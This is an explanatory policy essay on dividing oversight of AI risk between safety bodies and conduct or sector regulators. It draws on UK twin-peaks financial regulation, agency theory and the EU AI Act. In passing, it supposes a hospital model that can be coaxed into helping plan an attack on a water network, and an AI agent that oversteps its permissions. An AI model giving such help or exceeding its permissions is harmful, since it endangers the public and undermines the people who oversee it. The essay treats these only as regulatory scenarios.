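# Dividing oversight of AI risk among regulators and settling their disagreements

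## Safety regulators, conduct regulators and the bodies that oversee AI now

Governments divide the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) among several public authorities, partly because a single AI system can do several kinds of harm. The same language model may help a criminal break into a power grid, give a patient bad medical advice and steer a borrower towards the wrong loan, and a different authority is usually responsible for each. Financial regulators faced the same problems decades earlier of how to divide the work and who prevails when two authorities disagree.

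Suppose hospitals across a country use one AI model to summarise patient records, draft discharge letters and flag dangerous combinations of drugs. A government body that tests such models finds that this one can be coaxed into giving usable help to a person planning an attack on a water network. It wants the developer to withdraw the model at once, but the health regulator objects. Hospitals have rebuilt their routines around the model, the clerks who once did the work by hand have left, and an overnight shutdown will harm patients on wards the regulator can name. The testing body cannot estimate how likely the attack is. Each authority is doing its job, but the model must either keep running or stop while they settle the disagreement.

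In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the suspension within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount the episode as an example of a government relying on laws written for other purposes.

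A *safety body* is a public authority that mainly works to prevent severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI. A *conduct regulator* polices how firms treat customers, patients, workers or markets. A *sector regulator* is responsible for one industry, such as finance, medicines or aviation, and usually does the conduct work on AI there, as the health regulator does in the hospital case. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *developer* is the firm that builds a model, and the *deployer* is the firm that uses it in a product or service, here the hospital or the company that sold it the records software. In the hospital case, the safety body's complaint is against the developer, but the burden of acting on it falls first on deployers and their patients.

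### Where the division comes from

In 1995 Michael Taylor published a pamphlet called "Twin Peaks" with the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation in London. Godwin and Schmulow's *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks* describes it as the first examination of the model that now bears its name. Many countries then had one regulator for banks, another for insurers and another for securities firms. In 1996 Taylor argued that this arrangement assumed a separation between the industries that was disappearing. A conglomerate that sold both bank accounts and life insurance could have two regulators supervising the same activity.

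The *twin peaks* model divides financial regulation between two authorities by purpose. One checks that firms of every kind are sound enough to meet their obligations, which is called *prudential* regulation. The other checks how those same firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

A government could also merge its regulators into a single authority, and supporters of twin peaks base their case largely on the problems they think this would cause. Godwin and Schmulow report that conduct regulators tend to employ lawyers, who write prescriptive rules and enforce them after a breach, while prudential regulators tend to employ economists, who guide firms before anything goes wrong. In a merged authority, one of these cultures may come to dominate. The aims of conduct and prudential regulation can also conflict, and a single authority has to trade them off internally, which critics suspect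 it will do in a muddled way or too late.

Australia adopted the model first. Its government set up the Wallis Inquiry in 1996 to review the financial system. The inquiry recommended the split in March 1997, and the new structure followed in 1998. The Netherlands, Belgium, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and South Africa adopted the model later.

Britain adopted twin peaks after its earlier system failed in the financial crisis. Under that "tripartite" system, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) shared responsibility for financial regulation, and the FSA directly supervised every regulated firm for both soundness and conduct. Adams and Cannon (2012) record in *Twin peaks regulation* that critics from 2007 onwards faulted the system for failing to prevent the crisis and for handling it badly, and the FSA for its "light touch". Northern Rock, HBOS and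 RBS all collapsed under the FSA's supervision. Godwin and Schmulow add that conduct regulation had come to dominate in Britain before the crisis, and they conclude from the collapses that one agency cannot enforce both soundness and conduct rules.

That conclusion is stronger than the British evidence supports. One agency held two jobs and supervised lightly, while three institutions shared responsibility for the system as a whole. Giving one agency two jobs is evidence against merging functions, but the shared responsibility is, if anything, evidence against dividing them without saying who acts in an emergency. Anyone who cites the tripartite failure as a lesson for AI has to say which of these problems they mean.

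The government chose to split the FSA's work between the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It published a Financial Services Bill in January 2012, and the resulting Act made the change. The PRA began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England. Legislation in 2016 made the Bank itself the PRA, acting through a Prudential Regulation Committee, so that one institution would be responsible for monetary policy and for prudential policy covering both individual firms and the whole financial system.

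The PRA protects the soundness of firms and, through it, the stability of the financial system. The FCA's strategic objective is to make the relevant markets function well. Under that, its operational objectives are to protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and to promote competition.

These aims usually support each other, since a bank that cheats its customers tends to face losses later. They conflict when a bank is weak. Godwin and Schmulow quote a British parliamentary committee's observation that keeping a bank open can serve its consumers well while closing it serves stability. Customers of a failing bank want to reach their money and keep their mortgages, but each week of delay in closing it may add to the losses and spread them to the institutions that lent to it.

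Enforcing conduct rules can also threaten a bank's safety. Suppose a bank has £8 billion of its own funds against £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8%, and the law requires 6%. The FCA finds that the bank mis-sold insurance and wants it to pay customers the £3 billion it owes them in compensation now. Paying takes the ratio to 5%, below the minimum, and if depositors notice and rush to withdraw their money, the same customers may lose more than they gained. For an extreme version of this case, British law lets the PRA, in limited circumstances, forbid an action that the FCA intends. This kind of power of one regulator over another is called a *restraint veto*, and Godwin and Schmulow believe that Britain is the only twin-peaks country to have one.

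### How far an AI model resembles a bank

Much of the division of work between the PRA and the FCA also applies to an AI safety body and the conduct regulators. The safety body looks for rare, very large harms and tries to act before they occur. The conduct regulators need different staff because they deal with frequent, smaller harms to people they can identify, often after a complaint.

The link between small and large harms in finance also applies to AI. Godwin and Schmulow describe American subprime lending as consumer abuse that helped set off a financial crisis. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) oversteps its permissions, it is a nuisance in a restaurant's booking system but could cause a disaster in a power grid's control room. The same fault would then concern both a conduct regulator and a safety body, and the conduct regulator might well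 see it first.

The analogy with banking is weakest in what is being regulated. A bank has one licence and one balance sheet. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in 2013 that about 2,000 British firms would answer to both new regulators, the PRA and the FCA. For each firm, both regulators would be overseeing the same entity, and each would know who the other was. A frontier model, by contrast, may be built into thousands of products, sold by deployers who had no part in building it. A safety body that orders the model's withdrawal removes a component from all of these products, including those doing no harm. It may face objections from the regulators of health, finance, transport and energy in the same week, and perhaps none of them would have a full list of the firms affected.

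The developer may also be beyond the reach of British regulators. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can make a foreign bank apply for a licence if it wants British depositors, but has no equivalent requirement for a foreign frontier model used in a British hospital.

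The danger in AI also differs from the danger in banking. Prudential regulators worry that a bank will fail, and the bank's owners mostly share that worry because they would lose their money. An AI developer can be in excellent financial health while its model helps an attacker, and the model may be dangerous precisely because it works well. So a safety body cannot count on the developer's interest in its own survival to help prevent harm.

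AI has no measure with the standing of a bank's capital ratio, and this is the difference that matters most for settling disagreements. The ratio divides a bank's own funds by its assets, weighted for risk. A supervisor can calculate it every quarter and compare it with a legal minimum. The ratio can mislead, but the bank and both regulators know how it is defined and what the minimum is, so an argument about closing a bank starts from a measure that was set before the dispute.

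AI safety bodies have test results but no agreed way to judge from them whether a model is safe enough. In November 2026, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing organisation, wrote to the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The law sets no threshold either. The Commons committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply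 different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

In the hospital case, this puts the safety body at a disadvantage. The health regulator can count the wards that would lose the system. The safety body can report how often the model gave dangerous help in its tests, but it then has to argue about what that rate means outside the laboratory. A PRA official who finds a bank's capital ratio at 5%, below the 6% minimum, does not have to win such an argument before acting.

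Authorities also know how to close a bank, for instance by moving its accounts to a stronger one. Replacing an AI model can be harder, because hospital software tuned to one model, for example, may not work with another. Some releases cannot be undone at all. The standard example of such an *irreversible release* is publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may then hold a copy and an order to withdraw it affects only those who choose to obey.

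### Who oversees AI at the end of 2026

Britain has many conduct and sector regulators with some authority over AI, but no AI safety body with legal powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI, none dedicated to it. Three gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February: Ofcom (communications), the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Their powers apply where someone deploys or uses an AI system. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or require approval before its launch.

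The regulators were also short of money. The equality commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. As a result, much of the enforcement is reactive. On this evidence, the health regulator in the hospital case might have authority over the hospital's use of the model but little over the model itself.

AISI is the nearest thing Britain has to a safety body. It was set up in November 2023 and has more than 100 technical specialists who test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Its website describes it as a research organisation within a government department. The Commons committee said that "AISI is not a regulator" and that, because developers cooperate voluntarily, it has no guarantee of seeing a model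 before release, of hearing about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. It therefore lacks a *stop power*, the power to halt a firm's training, release or running of a model.

Events in the autumn showed how much AISI's access to new models depends on goodwill. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and puts the interruption at 17 days. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by mid-October AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It describes the American step as a block rather than a request, but the difference hardly mattered to AISI, which had no legal right to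 access either way. In his October statement Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems, but AISI still depended on those developers for access to the models.

The government has since increased AISI's funding without changing its legal status. The October Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about seven times the equality commission's yearly budget. Narayan (2026), writing to the Commons committee's chair on 23 September, said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not promise a bill. Three weeks later, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but attached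 no sanction. The same announcement said that ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks.

On 18 November the Commons committee called for legislation and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It mentions no new powers for the institute.

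If the hospital dispute arose in Britain in December 2026, AISI could take its findings to the developer and to ministers, but the developer could decline to act on them. Britain has yet to create a safety regulator for AI, so there would be no order for the health regulator to contest and no formal disagreement between two regulators.

National authorities in the European Union and the EU's AI Office have had powers to enforce the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to *Закон за изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart that cites the European Commission. In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains that US federal safeguards are largely voluntary and that the binding rules come from states such as California, New York and Illinois. AISI's US federal counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, based on figures in WSOC-TV's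 *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

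## Whether to divide oversight or give it to one body

A government that wants legal powers over frontier models can create a body that works only on safety, or it can make one AI authority responsible for all AI risks, from attacks on water networks to unfair loan decisions. Economists and political scientists have studied the same choice in banking, nuclear power and offshore drilling. Much of the case for dividing the work is based on how officials spend their time.

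### How an agency comes to neglect one of its goals

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), modelled a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version with two tasks, an hour on either costs the worker the same effort. If t₁ and t₂ are the hours on each task, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards per hour, the worker chooses the hours that maximise

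b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the cost of the effort. Whenever b₁ is larger than b₂, every hour goes to the first task, however much the employer values the second.

Suppose one AI authority both settles complaints and tests models for rare dangers. Ministers can count the complaints it settles each month but not the attacks its testing prevents. Staff therefore get less credit for an hour of testing than for an hour on complaints, and they spend the week on complaints. This can happen even if they all think testing matters more.

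Holmström and Milgrom describe two remedies. The employer can weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, or can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. The second remedy supports creating a separate safety body, whose staff would have no complaints to settle. But separation does not make prevented disasters easier to count, so the safety body will do its work well only if its staff care about it or someone finds another way to judge their work.

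Eric Biber applied the idea to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency with several goals will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. The US Forest Service, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than it can assess the wildlife in its forests. Making another agency responsible for wildlife would create a stronger advocate for the animals, but the two agencies would still disagree about which trees to cut.

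British regulators already have two such goals, because they must support economic growth as well as prevent harm. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that the two need not be in tension, and mentions the ICO's advice service for start-ups. He may be right about most cases, but it is much harder for a regulator to list the harms it has prevented than the start-ups it has advised.

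### Whether breaking up the agency helps

The best-known test of the argument is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law made the AEC responsible both for encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and for protecting the public from it. Critics came to believe that encouraging the industry was weakening the AEC's protection of the public. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development of nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety.

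Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate. It reported in 1979 that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Congress had changed the agency's legal mission, but the NRC had inherited its regulatory staff and many of its practices from the AEC.

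The Kemeny findings show that a new statute does not quickly change how staff think. A government that creates an AI safety regulator by moving a team out of a ministry that promotes AI should expect the team to keep some of the ministry's habits. The accident does not prove that the break-up failed, however, because the AEC had approved the reactor's construction in 1969 and nobody can know how an undivided AEC would have behaved in the late 1970s.

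Christopher Carrigan questions the remedy more directly in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from offshore oil and also oversaw the safety of drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, many critics blamed this combination, and the government split the agency into three. Carrigan compared the performance of US federal agencies and found that those combining regulation with other work tended to perform worse. But he doubts the combination explains the failure in the Gulf of Mexico. The revenue and drilling staff already worked in largely separate divisions, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure from politicians of both parties, who wanted more domestic oil.

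The average that Carrigan reports should also be interpreted with care, because Congress does not assign mandates at random. It may combine tasks that are hard to separate, and an agency with such a job could do badly under any structure.

Both the nuclear and the oil agencies had to restrain an industry while helping it grow or collecting money from it. Merging an AI safety body with a conduct regulator would avoid that conflict, because both restrain firms. The merger would still create the measurement problem that Holmström and Milgrom describe, though in a milder setting than the AEC's. The nuclear case therefore supports keeping the promotion of AI away from those who regulate it more strongly than it supports separating catastrophic risks from everyday ones.

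### Capture and overlap

A regulator is *captured* when it serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. This seldom requires a bribe, since officials may hope for a job in the industry or depend on firms for their understanding of the technology. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) how dividing a regulator can make capture harder.

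In their model, a regulator learns something that a firm would pay to keep from the government. A single regulator who knows everything can sell the firm complete silence. If two regulators each hold part of the information, neither knows what the other will report, so a deal with one is worth less to the firm. The government can then keep each regulator honest with a smaller reward. In the hospital case, the safety body would hold the test results and the health regulator would hold reports from the wards. A developer that persuaded one to keep quiet would still risk a report from the other.

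This protection disappears if the two regulators agree to stay silent or rely on the same source of information. If a developer supplies all the evidence to both, one false account can mislead them both. Division can also give firms a new way to escape strict oversight. According to Computer Weekly, Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, wanted regulators to have powers to share information so that technology companies could not pick the regulator that suited them or play one against another. A firm that can choose its regulator will look for the more lenient one, but it has little to gain from such tactics if it must satisfy both.

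Regulators with overlapping duties may also catch each other's honest mistakes. Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that governments were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. Engineers fit aircraft with spare systems because one may work when another fails, and Landau thought agencies could back each other up in the same way. This reasoning requires the failures to be independent, and two regulators who run the same test on the same model will probably miss the same danger.

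Unlike a machine with a spare, an agency may make less effort when another agency can do the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Michael Ting, 2003) models several agencies that can each work towards the same result, though the effort is a burden to them. If one of them wants what the legislature wants, the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone. Ting found that redundancy helps more when the agencies' aims differ from the legislature's, because no single agency can then be relied on to do the job.

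Britain has at least 13 regulators with a remit over AI, but only AISI tests frontier models for them. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's work was very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over the "upstream layer" where developers build models. Sharing AISI is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but the danger is that if all the regulators accept its results, a model will have been checked only once.

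### What overlapping regulators cost

American banking offers an unusually clean comparison of two regulators doing the same job. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and at many banks the two take turns conducting examinations at preset intervals, usually of 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the two supervisors at the same bank. Because the schedule determines which supervisor comes next, they didn't have to worry that weak banks had attracted the stricter one.

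Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. When the rotation put banks under federal supervision, they also reported worse assets and lower returns, and they held more capital. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance.

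The study found that state supervisors gave more weight to local economic conditions, and that differences in resources explained part of the gap. It found no evidence that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. So two honest regulators with identical rules can treat the same firm differently because they answer to different constituencies. AI regulators could diverge more, since they share no equivalent of the five-point scale.

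The results can also be read in favour of overlap, because two supervisors found more problems than the lenient one would have found alone. A bank with only a lenient state supervisor would have had nobody to notice its bad loans. The rotation corrected this at every second examination, though the next state examination could undo some of the correction, and the bank never had a settled standard to meet.

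Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova measured the burden of divided oversight on firms across the US economy in *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025). They analysed the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of rules and notices, to find which agencies handled which topics. A topic's fragmentation score is lowest when one agency handles it and rises as more agencies share it. They then linked the topics to the firms they affect. Firms with more fragmented oversight had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small firms more likely to leave.

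Some of this burden came from redundancy, such as answering the same question twice, but inconsistency between agencies mattered more. In AI oversight, a shared reporting form can reduce duplication, but it cannot help a hospital supplier whose safety regulator forbids what its health regulator requires. Dealing with several regulators is also harder for small firms. A large developer can employ a legal team for each regulator, while a small company that adapts the developer's model for hospitals may have no lawyer.

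The study measures what fragmentation costs firms but not how it benefits the public. If a second agency stopped a dangerous product, the study's figures would include the firm's lost sales but not the injuries avoided. Its results are good evidence that dividing oversight is expensive, but they cannot show that it does more harm than good.

### What people propose for AI

Two parliamentary committees called for a new British AI regulator within ten weeks of each other, for different reasons. The Commons committee responsible for business and technology started from the lack of legal powers over developers. Under its proposals, as summarised by the Society for Computers & Law, a new regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims and pause high-risk training. It could also delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. A significant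 change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

Under the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee would leave the first decision to the government because ministers are accountable to Parliament. Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, but they can't remove a laboratory scientist or a regulator. The weakness is that the same ministers promote AI as a source of growth. The plan would separate enforcement from politics, but the ministers setting the limits would, much like the old AEC, be trying both to promote a technology and to control its risks.

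The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends one independent oversight body, with a basis in law, covering the whole chain from developer to user. The committee started from people harmed by AI decisions who could not find anyone to put things right. It describes patchy laws under which many regulators deal with some AI harms and nobody coordinates them. Developers also use contracts to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify or prevent the harm.

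A single oversight body would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish breaches, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* adds that it would keep a public record of incidents. Keeping records centrally is an advantage over dividing oversight. If one model makes the same mistake in a hospital, a bank and a benefits office, three regulators may each see an isolated error, while one body could recognise a fault in the model.

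None of these functions requires the government to close Ofcom or the ICO, so a "single" AI regulator would probably become a fourteenth regulator, with a broader view than the others but handling some of the same cases. The Committee on Standards in Public Life raised this objection years earlier. It thought that a new AI regulator would inevitably overlap with existing ones and preferred a central body to advise them, as Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports.

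Existing regulators have shown more interest in a coordinating body than in a single authority over AI, but their support is less firm than some coverage suggests. Computer Weekly reported that those who gave evidence in February favoured a coordinating body over a "super-regulator". In the transcript, however, Breeze called the matter a live debate and said Ofcom would want any such body to delegate to it where Ofcom had the expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. Malcolm did not choose between the two models.

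Breeze's reasoning depended on what kind of technology AI is. Governments have no single regulator for everything that uses electricity, and leave toasters, trains and hospital equipment to different authorities. They do have a dedicated regulator for medicines, the comparison that Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, had put to the witnesses. AI is like electricity in some respects and like medicines in others. An automated loan decision raises questions that a financial regulator understands better than any AI specialist, whereas a model that can help plan an attack on a water network is dangerous before any industry has bought it.

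Relying on sector regulators works badly where the regulator is weak or missing. Stephenson described healthcare as well regulated and the social security system as less so. She said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of the cases they had not permanently left. Coordination among existing regulators would not create one where there is none, and it becomes harder as more regulators take part. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has four regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, and Breeze thought four "about right" partly for that reason.

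Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed a compromise in his AI (Regulation) Bill. He explains that it would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. The Authority would be well suited to the everyday harms that Stephenson described, but it would do less about a dangerous frontier model unless it or a regulator it coordinates also had the power to stop one. South Africa's draft national AI policy also relied on sector authorities, but it was only a draft, so it doesn't show how they would cope in practice.

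In the United States, Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency with a broad remit. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, also suspects that AI needs a specialised regulator. Writing in Persuasion, he says Congress made a mistake when it put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which it had designed for railways, because trucking has very different economics. He notes that Congress later created the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Federal Aviation Administration for air travel. But his aviation example supports dividing oversight, because the Board controlled fares and routes while the Administration took charge of safety.

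Fukuyama also warns that the US government lacks the expertise to make good decisions about AI. If it hires private firms to fill the gap, the largest companies may shape their own regulation. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would begin to address the shortage. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says the bill would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, about ten times its current allocation. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents, but the centre's standards would remain voluntary.

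None of the British proposals has become government policy. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to answer the human rights report has passed with no commitments. Liam Byrne (2026), the Commons committee's chair, published the four principles the Prime Minister gave him on 30 November in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and none calls for a new regulator.

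### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

The Commons committee's proposal also separates the institute that tests models from the authority that acts on the results. Medicines regulators and aviation authorities often combine scientific assessment with enforcement, so the separation needs a justification.

One reason to divide oversight is that a developer may show its failures more readily to scientists who cannot punish it. Mint's *AI oversight* notes that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and that many came from the AI companies, often for less pay. If they became enforcement officers, the institute might lose some of its access and recruits. The committee says that both voluntary cooperation and access to talent need protecting.

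However, voluntary candour is least reliable when a developer has something to hide. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on goodwill, but developers would then know that its findings could lead to an order against them, and would have a reason to be guarded even if another authority issued the order. Separating AISI from the authority that issues orders would therefore preserve some candour, but probably less than supporters of separation hope.

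The better reason to separate testing from the power to approve or suspend models is that testers make mistakes. Suppose AISI tests a model and reports nothing alarming, and the model later helps someone attack a hospital. If AISI also decides whether to suspend the model, it must first admit that its own tests missed something. A separate regulator can ask what went wrong without defending an earlier judgment. Separation also protects the scientists from pressure to clear a model, since a minister who wants it on the market has less reason to pressure people who cannot approve it.

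Separation also means the regulator must act on evidence it did not produce. In the letter that the Prime Minister read out, AISI's directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Scientists should say when they are uncertain, but a regulator that receives such a sentence about a particular model must still decide within days whether to suspend it. It will need staff who can question the scientists about the tests and recognise a poor answer from the developer. Without them, it will either approve whatever AISI approves or defer to whoever argues most confidently.

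### When division is worth its cost

A separate safety body is most valuable when its work would otherwise lose out to tasks with visible results. Testing for rare, severe harm could lose out in this way even if every official in a merged authority were honest and diligent. A government could reduce the problem within a single authority by giving the safety staff their own budget and a head who reports directly to Parliament. But that money would still be easier to divert to other work than a separate agency's budget, especially in a year when complaints double.

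Dividing oversight also requires two sources of information, such as the safety body's own tests and the reports that sector regulators receive from hospitals and banks. The bodies keep more of the benefit of division if each makes its own assessment before sharing findings than if they start from a common conclusion.

The supply of specialists limits how far oversight can practically be divided. AISI has about 100 technical specialists. Ofcom has about 60 experts in AI and machine learning, Breeze told the human rights committee, and some 150,000 online services to oversee. Suppose a proper review of a frontier model takes 60 specialists at once. A body with 100 could do it, but if those 100 were split equally between two bodies, neither could.

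A new British regulator would need lawyers and investigators, who need not come from AISI, and enough technical staff of its own to challenge a test result, but it would not need to duplicate AISI's laboratory. Separating the two bodies is probably worthwhile if the regulator can recruit technical staff without leaving AISI short of them. Otherwise, the government would do better to give the legal powers to one well-staffed safety body, have outsiders review its decisions, and leave complaints about loans and medical advice with the regulators who already handle them.

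Dividing oversight will be expensive, even if the regulators are well staffed, if they give firms incompatible instructions. In the American data, inconsistency accounted for more of the burden than duplication did. Before creating a second body, legislators therefore need to settle which decisions each body makes and whose instruction a firm must follow when the two conflict.

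## Drawing the line between the safety body and the sector regulators

Officials would struggle to apply a law that gave "catastrophic risk" to the safety body and everything else to the sector regulators. When a hospital's AI model begins to give strange answers, nobody knows at first whether the cause is a badly written instruction in one ward's software or a weakness that an attacker could use against a water network. The officials who take the first call need a rule they can apply with the few facts they have.

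Legislators could draw the line by layer (the model or its use), by firm, by severity of harm, by stage of a model's life, or by the kind of question officials must answer.

### The model or its use

If the line follows the layers of the technology, the safety body regulates models and the sector regulators regulate how firms use them. The safety body can test a model and order its developer to fix or withdraw it. The health regulator can tell a hospital to stop using a product but has no power over the model inside it.

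*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, proposes this division for Britain. Existing regulators would keep overseeing how AI is used, a new independent regulator would oversee frontier AI companies, and AISI would stay outside the new regulator as a source of expertise. Developers under the new regulator would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give regulators, users and firms that build on their models the information those groups need.

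GovAI's researchers suggest deciding which models to cover by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The threshold could be fixed at 10²⁶ operations, or it could be set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. If that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and it would rise when someone trained a larger one.

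Proponents of regulating models directly argue that developers know the most about a model and can change it, whereas a user such as a hospital cannot retrain one. They add that many industries may come to depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect them all. They compare the arrangement to the one for medicines, where the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and the doctor must still prescribe it properly.

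Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶. Models of that type also perform better when given more computing power for each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Ritchie and colleagues accept part of this objection, and expect regulators to adjust the threshold and add other measures, such as the number of users or the presence of dangerous capabilities.

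Changing the threshold would not settle who is responsible for AI agents. An agent combines a model with *scaffolding*, the software that lets the model take actions. If one firm trains the model, another writes the scaffolding and a bank sets the permissions, a wrong payment could be the fault of any of them, or of no one in particular. Ritchie and colleagues add that British law often bases liability on what a person knew or intended, so it may hold nobody responsible for what an agent does.

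Some uses of AI may also have no regulator. Misleading political content made with AI might fall to Ofcom, to the Electoral Commission or to neither, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Splitting oversight between models and uses protects people only if some regulator is responsible for the use in question.

### How the EU divides models from systems

The EU has written this kind of division into law, with large exceptions. The AI Act distinguishes a *general-purpose AI model* from an *AI system*, the product or service that uses a model. Article 88(1) gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National *market surveillance authorities*, which check products on sale and can order them off the market, enforce the rules on most systems.

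An amending regulation known as the Omnibus changed this division of oversight on 27 July 2026. Under the new Article 75(1), published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model in it. The AI Office also took over supervision of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The table combines these changes with the national allocation in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*.

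| Model or system | Supervisor | Article |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Commission, through the AI Office | 88(1) |
| Systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also developed the model | AI Office, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, justice, and certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities | 75(1)(a) |
| Systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine | AI Office | 75(1)(b) |
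| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | The product's existing national authority | 74(3) |
| High-risk systems that financial institutions provide or use for financial services | National financial supervisor | 74(6) |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration and justice | Data protection authority or an equivalent | 74(8) |

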